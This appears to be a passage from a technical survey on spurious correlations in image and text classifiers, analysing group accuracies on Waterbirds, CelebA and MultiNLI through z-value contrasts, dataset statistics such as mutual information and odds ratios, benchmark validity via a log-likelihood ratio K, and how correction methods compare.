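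Wang and Wang prove that $t$ rises steadily with the correlation, as long as the attribute is not too much easier to read than the core feature. When the core feature's separability is 2, the limit on the attribute's separability is 12.9. Above that limit, if the correlation is nearly perfect, several classifiers can do equally well on the training data, some relying on the core feature and others on the attribute.

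Separability can matter as much as the correlation itself. Wang and Wang varied the separability of the core feature and the attribute in a synthetic example with 99.9% alignment, keeping the training proportions the same. Accuracy on uncorrelated test data was only 52.8% when the core feature had separability 2 and the attribute had separability 5. Raising the core feature's separability to 5 increased accuracy to 82.7%, and then lowering the attribute's to 2 increased it to 97.0%.

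In this model, neither attribute imbalance nor the complete absence of water backgrounds does any harm. In both cases the background is independent of the label in the training data, so any weight on it would only add noise. The best classifier gives the background no weight, so a new background does not change its predictions.

### Rare waterbirds and a correlated background

If 90% of the training birds are landbirds and 90% of each kind are on the matching background, waterbirds on land make up only 1% of the data. The best classifier then has $t=0.37$ and $b=1.09$. Its average accuracy on data with the training proportions is 97.3%, but its WGA is 54.3%, little better than guessing.

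The table shows what three corrections to the training data would do.

| Training data | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.4% | 93.9% | 54.3% | 86.4% |
| Classes balanced | 96.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% | 96.7% |
| Correlation removed | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| All four groups balanced | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

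Balancing the classes raises worst-group accuracy from 54.3% to 78.7%. It doesn't weaken the shortcut, because 90% of the birds of each kind are still on their usual background. The weight on the background rises slightly, from 0.37 to 0.39, and the share of birds at the decision boundary that belong to aligned groups rises from 68.7% to 69.7%.

The gain doesn't require new training either. If the original classifier keeps its weights and only its bias changes to zero, WGA is 79.6%.

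Removing the correlation while keeping nine landbirds for every waterbird raises WGA less, to 73.8%, even though the classifier then ignores the background completely. The weighting that Schrouff and colleagues studied would remove the correlation in this way. Ranked by WGA, this correction would come below the one that leaves the shortcut in place.

### Splitting four accuracies into three contrasts

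The four accuracies contain enough information to tell these corrections apart, but their differences in percentage points don't reliably show how much the classifier depends on the background. In the uncorrected case, moving a landbird from land to water lowers accuracy by 5.5 points, while moving a waterbird from water to land lowers it by 32.1. The classifier applies the same background weight $t$ to every image, but landbirds lose less accuracy because most of them are far from the decision boundary.

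The inverse of $\Phi$ removes this distortion. It converts each accuracy into a $z$-value, the number of standard deviations between the group's average score and the boundary. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In the example, the wrong background lowers the $z$-value by 0.99 for each kind of bird.

Write $z_{+-}$ for a landbird on water, with the label's sign first and the attribute's second, and so on for the other groups. Three contrasts then describe the differences between the groups:

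$$\begin{aligned}
C_{\text{class}}&=\tfrac14\left[(z_{++}+z_{+-})-(z_{-+}+z_{--})\right],\\
C_{\text{attribute}}&=\tfrac14\left[(z_{++}+z_{-+})-(z_{+-}+z_{--})\right],\\
C_{\text{alignment}}&=\tfrac14\left[(z_{++}+z_{--})-(z_{+-}+z_{-+})\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The class contrast compares landbirds with waterbirds, the attribute contrast compares land backgrounds with water backgrounds, and the alignment contrast compares matching with mismatched backgrounds. These three contrasts and the mean of the four $z$-values determine the four group accuracies exactly.

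Substituting the formula for $z_{y,a}$ into these contrasts, with $D=m_1+t^2m_2$, gives a class contrast of $b/\sqrt D$, an alignment contrast of $t\,m_2/\sqrt D$ and an attribute contrast that is always zero. Changing only the background from water to land moves the average score by $2t\,m_2$, which is twice the alignment contrast when expressed in standard deviations, so the alignment contrast directly measures reliance on the background in this model.

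| Training data | WGA | Class contrast | Alignment contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54.3% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Classes balanced | 78.7% | 0 | 0.52 |
| Correlation removed | 73.8% | 0.78 | 0 |
| All four groups balanced | 92.1% | 0 | 0 |

The contrasts also explain why the original WGA was so low. The mean $z$-value is 1.32, and a waterbird on land loses 0.72 for being a waterbird and another 0.50 for being on the wrong background, which leaves about 0.1. Without the transform, even the direction of the change in reliance would be wrong. Reliance rises when the classes become balanced, but the average accuracy gap between aligned and conflicting groups falls from 18.8 percentage points to 17.9.

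Similar calculations are standard in signal-detection theory, which studies how an observer decides whether a signal is present. The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well the observer can distinguish signal from noise, from the *criterion*, how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, gives the usual formulas:

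$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

Here $H$ is the share of signals that the observer reports, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z(\cdot)$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. These measures apply to birds if "landbird" is the signal and the sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ are calculated separately for each background. The attribute contrast is then a quarter of the difference in sensitivity between land and water. The class contrast is the average criterion with its sign reversed, and the alignment contrast is half the difference in criterion between the backgrounds. A shortcut thus changes how readily the classifier predicts "landbird" on each background. A background that makes birds harder to recognise lowers the sensitivity.

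*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses the same theory to study how a vision-language model assesses damaged buildings, and it gives a similar warning about benchmarks. If many of the buildings in a benchmark are dangerous, a model that more readily calls buildings dangerous can be more accurate without being any better at telling dangerous buildings from safe ones.

An accuracy of exactly 0 or 100% has no finite $z$-value, so small groups need an adjustment. The usual one adds half a correct answer and half a wrong answer to the count. A group with 642 correct answers out of 642 would have an adjusted accuracy of 642.5/643, or 99.92%, and a $z$-value of 3.16. As *FearCaut-Qwen* notes for hits and false alarms, adjusting the two rates differently can bias the criterion.

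### The contrasts on Waterbirds

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Nilesh Kumar, 2026) reports the group accuracies of three ResNet-50 networks, each trained once on Waterbirds. One used ordinary training (ERM), one used group balancing with the true groups, and one used balancing with groups that Kumar inferred by blurring the training images. If blurring an image changed a trained network's prediction, Kumar assumed that the background did not help to classify that image. Within each class, the method then gave equal weight to the group of images whose predictions changed and the group whose predictions did not.

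The accuracies are Kumar's, and the contrasts follow from them.

| | ERM | Inferred groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| Class contrast | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Attribute contrast | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Alignment contrast | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

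Balancing with the true groups reduced both the class contrast and the alignment contrast. The $z$-value of the worst group, waterbirds on land, rose by 0.89. The smaller alignment contrast accounts for 0.60 of this and the smaller class contrast for 0.29, while the other changes nearly cancel. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from weaker dependence on the background, and about a third from removing a general preference for landbirds.

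The inferred groups achieved 82% of the same gain in WGA but only 64% of the reduction in the alignment contrast. Their gain depended more on the class contrast, which contributed 0.32 of a total rise of 0.69. Kumar's detection rates explain the difference. Blurring flagged about 70% of the conflicting images, but also 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the aligned groups are large, 293 of the 462 flagged images were aligned. Giving equal weight to the inferred groups removed the class imbalance completely but the correlation only partly, since by these counts about 82% of the landbirds and 74% of the waterbirds were still on the matching background.

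On land, sensitivity was 2.93 after ordinary training and 2.92 after balancing with the true groups. The second network was evidently no better at distinguishing the two kinds of bird there, although its accuracy on waterbirds was 28.5 points higher. Its criterion had shifted, so it predicted "landbird" less often on that background and also made more mistakes on landbirds. On water, sensitivity improved from 2.29 to 2.66.

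The $z$-value of a group with accuracy $p$ and $n$ test images has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}\,/\,\varphi(z)$. *ExMap* (2024) lists 2,255 test images for each landbird group in Waterbirds and 642 for each waterbird group. With these sizes, each contrast has a standard error of about 0.04 for the ERM network and 0.03 for the network balanced with the true groups. The fall in the alignment contrast is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images. The fall in the attribute contrast, from 0.16 to 0.07, is only about two standard errors.

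Very high accuracies are the least precise on this scale. Landbirds on land, with 99.7% accuracy, have an error of 0.13, the largest of any group despite their many images. Differences between training runs add uncertainty, and one run of each method is not enough to measure it.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) provides some evidence that the alignment contrast depends on the background in real networks too. It tested a trained Waterbirds classifier on 1,000 images with the background blanked out and with the bird blanked out. The alignment contrast was 0.70 with the classifier's usual input, 0.17 when mainly the bird was visible, and 1.04 when mainly the background was visible.

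The separation was imperfect because the masks came from the classifier's own selection of image regions. A classifier given only the background could not distinguish landbirds from waterbirds on land, so if it classified 90.6% of the landbirds correctly, it would classify only 9.4% of the waterbirds correctly. The measured accuracy for waterbirds on land was 34.5%, so the images probably still contained traces of the bird.

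### Other causes of the same contrasts

Each contrast describes a pattern of errors that can have more than one cause. Suppose a classifier is right about 92.1% of the birds in every group, but a tenth of the waterbird test labels are wrong. Its measured accuracy on each waterbird group would be 83.7%, which gives a class contrast of 0.22 even though the classifier does not favor landbirds.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are landbirds. Such errors may explain part of the class contrast of 0.16 that remained in Kumar's network after group balancing, since training no longer favoured either class.

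The effect of wrong training labels can resemble that of a shortcut more closely. A model that learns the labelling error Jones and Glocker introduced will predict "healthy" too readily for the mislabelled patient group, so its criterion will differ between patient groups, as it would if the model had learned a spurious correlation.

A single group that is hard to classify changes all three contrasts by the same amount. For example, lowering one group's accuracy from 92.1% to 70% changes each by 0.22. If the three contrasts are similar in size, it therefore makes sense to check the worst group for difficult images or wrong labels before looking for a mechanism that affects a whole class or background.

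Another possible cause is that some groups vary more than others, whereas the model uses the same spread of scores for every group. In fine-tuned networks, LaBonte and colleagues found that the features of the smaller groups in a class varied more in their most variable direction (their covariance matrices had a larger spectral norm). If the scores in the conflicting groups had a standard deviation 1.5 times as large as elsewhere, accuracy there would fall from 92.1% to 82.7% and the alignment contrast would be 0.24, even with no reliance on the background ($t=0$).

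An asymmetric correlation can also produce a class contrast when the classes are the same size. If 90% of landbirds are on land but waterbirds are split evenly between the two backgrounds, the best classifier in the model has an alignment contrast of 0.23 and a class contrast of −0.10. Its bias favours waterbirds to compensate for most backgrounds being land. CelebA has this kind of correlation between hair colour and sex.

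Whether rare and unseen attributes are harmless also depends on the model's assumptions that the features are fixed and that the classifier is fitted to the exact training proportions, as if it had unlimited data. With limited data, the classifier might give the background a small weight by accident. Suppose that all training images have land backgrounds and that $t$ is 0.1 instead of 0, with the bias adjusted to compensate. Accuracy on land would fall by only 0.1 points, to 92.0%, so training would barely penalize the mistake. On water, accuracy would be 87.0% for landbirds and 95.4% for waterbirds. The resulting alignment contrast of 0.14 would reflect real reliance on the background that was not caused by a spurious correlation in the training data.

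*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) studies a similar Gaussian model with a finite training set, in which the groups' relative sizes affect the worst group's error. Unlike these Gaussian models, real networks learn their features. *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (2025) found that how much a subgroup's share of the training data affects accuracy correlates with how far apart the subgroups are in the pretrained network's features. The same 9:1 attribute imbalance can therefore affect accuracy in one network but have almost no effect in another.

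## Measuring which mechanisms a dataset contains

Shortcuts, wrong labels and uneven variation can all produce the same pattern of group accuracies. An evaluator can narrow the possibilities before training a model by counting the examples in each group. For example, if the attribute and the label are unrelated in the training data, something other than a spurious correlation must explain a large alignment contrast.

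### What to compute from the counts

Yang and colleagues use one simple statistic for each mechanism. For class and attribute imbalance the statistic is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable's value. The entropy of a label $Y$, in bits, is

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

Entropy is 1 bit for a label with two equally common values and 0 for a label that never varies. Dividing the entropy by $\log_2 k$, where $k$ is the number of possible values, gives the *normalized entropy*, which is 1 whenever all values are equally common. A low normalized entropy means class imbalance when computed on the labels and attribute imbalance when computed on the attribute.

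For spurious correlation they use *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing the attribute $A$ reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(A;Y)=H(A)+H(Y)-H(A,Y),\qquad \text{norm } I(A;Y)=\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(A,Y)$ is the joint entropy of the attribute and label, which together define the group. The normalized version ranges from 0, when the attribute and label are independent, to 1, when each determines the other.

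In the Waterbirds training set, the label has an entropy of 0.782 bits, the background 0.825 and the group 1.068. The mutual information between label and background is therefore about 0.54 bits, and the normalized value is 2 × 0.54/1.61 = 0.67. The table gives the same calculation for CelebA, MultiNLI and the two imaginary chest-scan archives, A with a rare scanner and B with a scanner that predicts illness.

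| Training data | Normalized mutual information | Normalized entropy of labels | Normalized entropy of attribute | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 359 |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 15 |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 7 |
| Archive A | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Archive B | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 81 |

The first three columns separate the two archives perfectly, and the values for the real datasets agree with Yang and colleagues' published values. Their tables give mutual information in nats (natural logarithms) but entropy in bits, so recalculating from them without converting the units would give 0.46 for Waterbirds instead of 0.67.

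Yang and colleagues identify unseen attributes by checking whether the test set contains any group that has no training examples. The NICO++ test set does. This yes-or-no check counts a group with a single training example as seen, so it helps to report the size of the smallest group too. The check also needs attribute annotations. ImageNetBG, a set of photographs with swapped backgrounds, has none, so they classify it from their knowledge of how its makers built it.

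An evaluator should repeat the count on the test set, because a correlation is spurious only if it changes there. In the Waterbirds test set, the mutual information is zero. But in CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the test photographs, the same share as in training. The shift there comes from the scoring, because worst-group accuracy gives that small group as much weight as any other.

### How rarity distorts mutual information

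The last column of the table is a useful addition because mutual information depends on how common the labels and attribute values are, as well as on how strongly they are associated. The *odds ratio* depends only on the association. It divides the odds of being a waterbird on water by the odds of being a waterbird on land, and it is 1 when the background does not predict the bird. (For MultiNLI, it compares contradictions with the other two labels combined.)

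Yang and colleagues assembled CXRMultisite from the chest X-rays of two hospitals so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients come from the other. This is the same association as in archive B, and the odds ratio is again 81. But only about 1.5% of the patients have pneumonia, so there is little uncertainty about the label to reduce, and the normalized mutual information is 0.13 instead of 0.53. This is hardly higher than CelebA's, although the association is much stronger.

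Class balancing has the opposite effect on Waterbirds. It raises normalized mutual information from 0.67 to 0.71, while the odds ratio stays at 359.

Whether a dataset appears to contain a spurious correlation can also depend on the choice of statistic. Yang and colleagues mark every dataset with a normalized mutual information of 0.11 or more as having one, and no dataset with 0.04 or less, which seems to be a clear gap. The gap almost disappears with Cramér's V, another measure of association they report, which runs from 0 to 1. CelebA has a Cramér's V of 0.31 and is marked as spuriously correlated, while MultiNLI has 0.25 and is not.

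### Whether a model can read the attribute

A correlation in the counts does no harm if the model cannot detect the attribute. A network given only greyscale images, for example, can't use a correlation between colour and label, however strong. A network that can detect the attribute will rely on it most when it is easier to learn than the core feature. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics leave this out, though they expect networks to infer most of the attributes in their datasets easily.

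*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines these factors in one condition. Let $\alpha$ be the share of aligned examples, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features, meaning how readily the network picks each of them up. Early in training, the network learns the spurious feature faster if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c.$$

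At 95% alignment, a spurious feature satisfies the condition if it is 1.11 times as strong as the core feature, but at 60% alignment it would have to be five times as strong. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) likewise uses separate terms for the strength of the correlation and the simplicity of the spurious feature.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) turns part of this idea into an audit that requires no model of the task itself. It defines an attribute's *utility* as its mutual information with the label, and its *detectability* as how well a separate network can predict it from the input. Where the label influences the input, as a disease influences a scan, the audit trains this network on examples from one label at a time. Otherwise the network might appear to detect the attribute when it had only recognised the disease. The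 method extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), which controlled for the label in a similar way.

They applied the audit to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant from benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
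| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most worrying attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient. Image height is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic, and a network could infer it even after Drenkow and colleagues resized all the images to the same dimensions. Skin colour is fairly detectable but has no utility, so it offers no shortcut here.

To test whether a utility of 0.05 can matter, one experiment inserted an artificial mark that any network could detect, gave it that utility in training, and reversed its relation to the label at test. The classifier's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and the reversal complete, but it shows that a normalized mutual information as low as MultiNLI's does not make a dataset safe.

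The audit does not measure how hard the core feature is to learn. An evaluator can estimate this roughly by training the same network separately on two tasks, once to predict the label and once to predict the attribute, each time on a subset with groups of equal size, and comparing the two accuracies. Pan and colleagues' separability estimates serve the same purpose.

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, compare the two features directly. They estimate the *unique information* in the spurious feature $B$, which is the information about the label that $B$ provides and the core feature $F$ does not:

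$$\mathrm{Uni}(Y{:}B\mid F)=\min_Q I_Q(Y;B\mid F).$$

The minimum is over all joint distributions $Q$ that preserve the relation between the label and each feature in the data. On Waterbirds, the estimate fell from 0.167 bits to 0.0001 after group balancing, while worst-group accuracy rose from 29.8% to 86.6%. The journal version, *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), again reports that the measure agrees with worst-group accuracy.

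The definition is attractive, but the estimates are not yet reliable. Halder and colleagues sort the backgrounds and the birds into a small number of clusters before measuring how much information each carries about the label. They estimate about 0.17 bits for the background and less than 0.01 for the bird itself, but the background figure calculated from the counts is 0.54. The clusters evidently lose most of the information that distinguishes a gull from a sparrow.

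Their results on another dataset, in which a digit appears above a picture of a car or a truck, contain a clearer error. Group balancing makes the digit unrelated to the vehicle, so by their theorem its unique information should be zero, but they estimated 0.246 bits for one version of the dataset. For a second version, with the groups left unbalanced, they estimated 0.173 bits, close to the estimate for Waterbirds, yet worst-group accuracy was 90.7%.

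### Benchmarks that disagree

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Samuel Bell, Diane Bouchacourt and Levent Sagun started from the fact that benchmarks rank correction methods differently. Using worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues, they found only a mild correlation between scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a negative one between Waterbirds and NICO++. Last-layer retraining (DFR) came first on Waterbirds and second-last on NICO++. Scores varied about equally on Waterbirds and NICO++, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the disagreement can't be explained by every method reaching the ceiling on one of them.

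Some of this disagreement is probably noise. NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, with at most 50 test images for each combination, and the lowest accuracy among several hundred small groups varies a good deal by chance. In the setting where Yang and colleagues gave the methods no attribute labels, reweighting scored exactly 25.0% in all three runs, which is impossible for a group of 50, so the worst group must have been smaller. DFR came first on both datasets in that setting.

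Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark that is supposed to test corrections for spurious correlation:

- *ERM failure*: ordinary training should produce unequal accuracies across groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of the group accuracies, which ranges from 0.65 points on ImageNetBG to 35.7 on a version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST with coloured digits.
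- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies. The standard deviation across methods ranges from 2.2 points on ImageNetBG to 22.9 on CheXpert.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should rank methods in the same way as benchmarks of similar difficulty, and differently from the others.

Later studies suggest that many benchmarks would fail the first requirement. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular robustness benchmarks often contain no shift that would make a shortcut harmful, which would explain why ordinary training so often scores best on them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) adds that an average can hide the harm, and searches these benchmarks for coherent subsets of images where the usual pattern does not hold.

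The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues wanted one that would reflect the strength of the correlation, the difficulty of learning the attribute and the difficulty of learning the label. They train one network in the ordinary way and another with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks assign to the correct labels $Y_w$ of the images $X_w$ in the worst test group:

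$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_w\mid X_w,M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_w\mid X_w,M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

A high $K$ means group reweighting makes the worst group much easier to predict. The formula doesn't specify whether the logarithm is averaged over images. If it is, CelebA's value of 2.39 means the reweighted network gives the correct label about eleven times as much probability on a typical image as the unreweighted one. $K$ is called a Bayes factor, but it is more precisely a log-likelihood ratio because it compares two particular trained networks.

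They checked $K$ by altering datasets. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA, and when they added noise to the birds. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey, whereas mutual information stayed the same. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same $K$ as the original, 1.32. A new dataset of animals and plants photographed in Asia or Europe, where a simple classifier could not identify the continent, had a $K$ of only 0.22. Replacing group reweighting with GroupDRO gave nearly the same values across datasets (a correlation of 0.97), and so did changing the learning rate and batch size. But $K$ became less sensitive to the correlation as they introduced errors into the attribute annotations.

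### What K measures

The checks show that $K$ responds to a spurious correlation, but its values on the standard benchmarks suggest that it also responds to something else. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from Yang and colleagues and the last from Bell and colleagues.

| Dataset | Normalized mutual information | Normalized entropy of labels | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.61 | 2.39 |
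| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 0.47 | 1.35 |
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.15 |
| NICO++ | 0.04 | 0.98 | −0.47 |

(CivilComments consists of online comments that are toxic or not, with the groups of people they mention as the attribute. MetaShift consists of cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors.)

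$K$ is higher for CelebA than for Waterbirds, while mutual information is higher for Waterbirds. The order by $K$ may still be correct, since blond hair may be harder to recognise than a waterbird. A more serious problem is that $K$ is slightly higher for CheXpert than for Waterbirds. CheXpert's attribute, the patient's race and sex, gives almost no information about the label, and Yang and colleagues assign the dataset no spurious correlation.

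Class imbalance would explain this. In CheXpert, one label is nine times as common as the other, and group reweighting balances the classes as well as the attributes. All four datasets with unequal classes have a $K$ of at least 1.00, while the three with nearly equal classes have a $K$ of at most 0.18. This inference combines the two papers' results, and neither paper draws it. It rests on only seven datasets, two of which are text and therefore needed a different kind of network.

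The two-feature model from the previous section confirms that the effect is possible. Suppose that each network gives the exact probabilities for its own training distribution, both features have a separability of 2, and $K$ averages over images. A dataset with a class imbalance of 9:1 and no correlation, and therefore no shortcut, then has a $K$ of 0.43. This is higher than the 0.31 for a dataset with no class imbalance and a correlation that places 90% of the birds on the matching background.

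The animals and plants dataset, however, has a $K$ of only 0.22, even though Bell and colleagues gave it exactly the group sizes of Waterbirds, and so the same class imbalance of 3.3 to 1. The model predicts 0.19 for that imbalance alone. If class imbalance contributes about as much in Waterbirds, most of the 1.32 there presumably comes from the background. Class imbalance could contribute much more in CheXpert, where the classes are less equal and illness is harder to see. The best method on CheXpert in Bell and colleagues' comparison reweights classes and does not use attributes, which supports this possibility.

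A third network would settle the matter. If $M_{\text{class}}$ is a network trained with balanced classes, $K$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_w\mid X_w,M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_w\mid X_w,M_{\text{class}})}+\log\frac{P(Y_w\mid X_w,M_{\text{class}})}{P(Y_w\mid X_w,M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

The first part is the original $K$ with a class-balanced baseline in the denominator, and it measures what attribute information adds. The second part is the effect of balancing the classes. In the model, the first part is 0 for the imbalanced data and 0.31 for the correlated data. If it stays high for CheXpert, the class-imbalance explanation is wrong. The comparison has to use the same group for all three networks, since their worst groups may differ.

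The first part could still include attribute imbalance, because group reweighting also makes the attribute values equally common. To isolate the correlation, an evaluator could replace the group weights with $P(y)P(a)/P(y,a)$, the weights that Schrouff and colleagues studied, and compare the result with ordinary training. Those weights all equal 1 in a dataset without a correlation, so $K$ would be zero apart from differences between training runs.

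Convergent validity cannot detect the problem. If CheXpert and CelebA rank methods alike because both have unequal classes, their agreement will look like evidence that both measure spurious correlation. Psychologists also require *discriminant validity*, which means that a test does not agree too closely with tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied both criteria to 56 AI benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with each other. The equivalent here would be to check that a benchmark of spurious correlation ranks methods differently from datasets that have only class imbalance.

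### Choosing a method by the nearest K

Bell and colleagues recommend that practitioners compute $K$ for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use whichever method performs best there. They tested this rule on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. They compared it with always using GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with always using resampling, which had the best average over valid benchmarks only.

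The nearest-benchmark rule is reported as the best choice in five of the eight cases, but one of the five is a tie. In the other four, it beat the better alternative by 0.1 to 1.1 points of worst-group accuracy. On MetaShift, it lost by 7.7 points. Across the eight datasets, the rule averaged 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for always resampling and 71.5% for always using GroupDRO.

The test was also too easy for Waterbirds, because its nearest benchmark, Citybirds, is practically the same dataset. It was too hard for others, such as MetaShift, whose $K$ of 0.18 was far from the 0.80 of its nearest valid benchmark, the coloured digits. A larger collection of benchmarks might make the rule more useful, but the present results don't give a strong reason to prefer it to resampling.

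### The dispute over MultiNLI

Researchers disagree about whether MultiNLI contains a spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues list only attribute imbalance in it. Idrissi and colleagues call the link between negation words and contradiction a "mild spurious correlation", because it helps with only a small share of the sentence pairs. Bell and colleagues judge MultiNLI an invalid benchmark for spurious correlation, but they criticize its later use rather than the dataset itself, which its makers designed for another purpose.

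The counts explain much of the disagreement. Uncertainty about the label is 1.58 bits without information about negation and 1.03 bits in pairs with a negation word, a reduction of about a third. But such pairs are rare, so the average reduction over all pairs is less than 3%. Normalized mutual information combines the strength of the association and the rarity of the attribute into one low number, while the odds ratio of 7 and the attribute's normalized entropy of 0.37 measure them separately.

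MultiNLI meets the first two requirements for a valid benchmark, with standard deviations of nearly 11 points both across groups and across methods. It fails on convergent validity, because its agreement with other benchmarks does not depend on how similar their $K$ is. This failure is weaker evidence of invalidity than it looks, because most of those benchmarks consist of images, and Bell and colleagues warn that $K$ is not comparable between image and language networks. They excluded CivilComments from their test of the nearest-benchmark rule for that reason.

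MultiNLI's $K$ of −0.15 means that group reweighting did not help the worst group. The correlation may still be harmful, because the correction could have failed. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing MultiNLI discards too much useful data, or has a similar effect when training stops early, and that this cancels the benefit of removing the correlation. GroupDRO beat every other method they tried on this dataset by at least 8 points. $K$ for MultiNLI might therefore be clearly positive if calculated with GroupDRO instead of reweighting, even though the choice makes little difference on most datasets.

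## Which corrections help against which mechanism

Reweighting fails on MultiNLI where GroupDRO succeeds, so trying one correction on one dataset is weak evidence about the mechanism. In a much broader comparison in 2023, Yang and colleagues concluded that existing methods raise worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but help little with attribute imbalance and not at all with unseen attributes. This result still broadly holds, though the finding on spurious correlation rests mostly on datasets that also have unequal classes, and later work has made some progress on unseen attributes.

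### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

The comparison covered ordinary training (ERM) and 19 alternatives. Nine, such as resampling and reweighting, came from research on class imbalance. Six, including GroupDRO and last-layer retraining (DFR), were meant to improve performance on weak groups. Three were designed to learn features that behave alike in every group, and one, Mixup, trained on blends of two examples.

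For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and retrained the model with it using three random seeds. They did this with attribute labels for both the training and validation data, for the validation data only, and for neither. In total they trained over 10,000 models.

Without attribute labels, methods that need groups treat each class as a group. GroupDRO puts most weight on the class with the highest loss. LISA, which blends examples within and across groups, becomes Mixup, and the two have identical scores on all twelve datasets. On Waterbirds, LISA's worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with attribute labels and 77.5% without them, while GroupDRO's was 78.6% with them and 73.1% without.

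The main results come from the setting without attribute labels, where 16 of the alternatives to ERM can run. The table compares ERM's score with the highest score among those 16. Three of the datasets are new here. The task in MIMICNotes is to predict from clinical notes whether a hospital patient will die. MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Living17 has 17 classes of living things, with different subtypes of each class in training and testing.

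| Dataset | Mechanisms | ERM | Best alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | correlation | 82.1% | 85.1% | 3.0 |
| CelebA | correlation, class | 57.6% | 74.1% | 16.5 |
| Waterbirds | correlation, class, attribute | 69.1% | 89.0% | 19.9 |
| CXRMultisite | correlation, class, attribute | 50.1% | 61.8% | 11.7 |
| MIMICNotes | class | 80.4% | 84.0% | 3.6 |
| CheXpert | class, attribute | 41.7% | 75.8% | 34.1 |
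| CivilComments | class, attribute | 63.2% | 68.6% | 5.4 |
| MultiNLI | attribute | 66.4% | 66.8% | 0.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | attribute | 68.6% | 68.7% | 0.1 |
| NICO++ | class, attribute, unseen | 35.0% | 38.0% | 3.0 |
| ImageNetBG | unseen | 76.8% | 78.2% | 1.4 |
| Living17 | unseen | 27.7% | 33.1% | 5.4 |

Picking the highest of 16 scores exaggerates the gains, and some of the small gains may be due to chance. MultiNLI's classes are nearly equal in size, so adjusting for class frequency should make almost no difference there. Yet four methods that do so scored 2.2 to 2.8 points below ERM, which gives an idea of how much scores can vary by chance.

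Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by dominant mechanism, but only six of the twelve have a single dominant mechanism. MetaShift is the only dataset with just a spurious correlation, and no method gained more than 3.0 points on it. All the gains above 10 points come from datasets with very unequal classes. The best gain averages 15.2 points in the six datasets whose labels have a normalized entropy below 0.8, and 2.2 points in the other six. Methods that use only class labels help most where the classes are unequal, as on CelebA and CheXpert, so these gains are weak evidence that the methods counteract a correlation.

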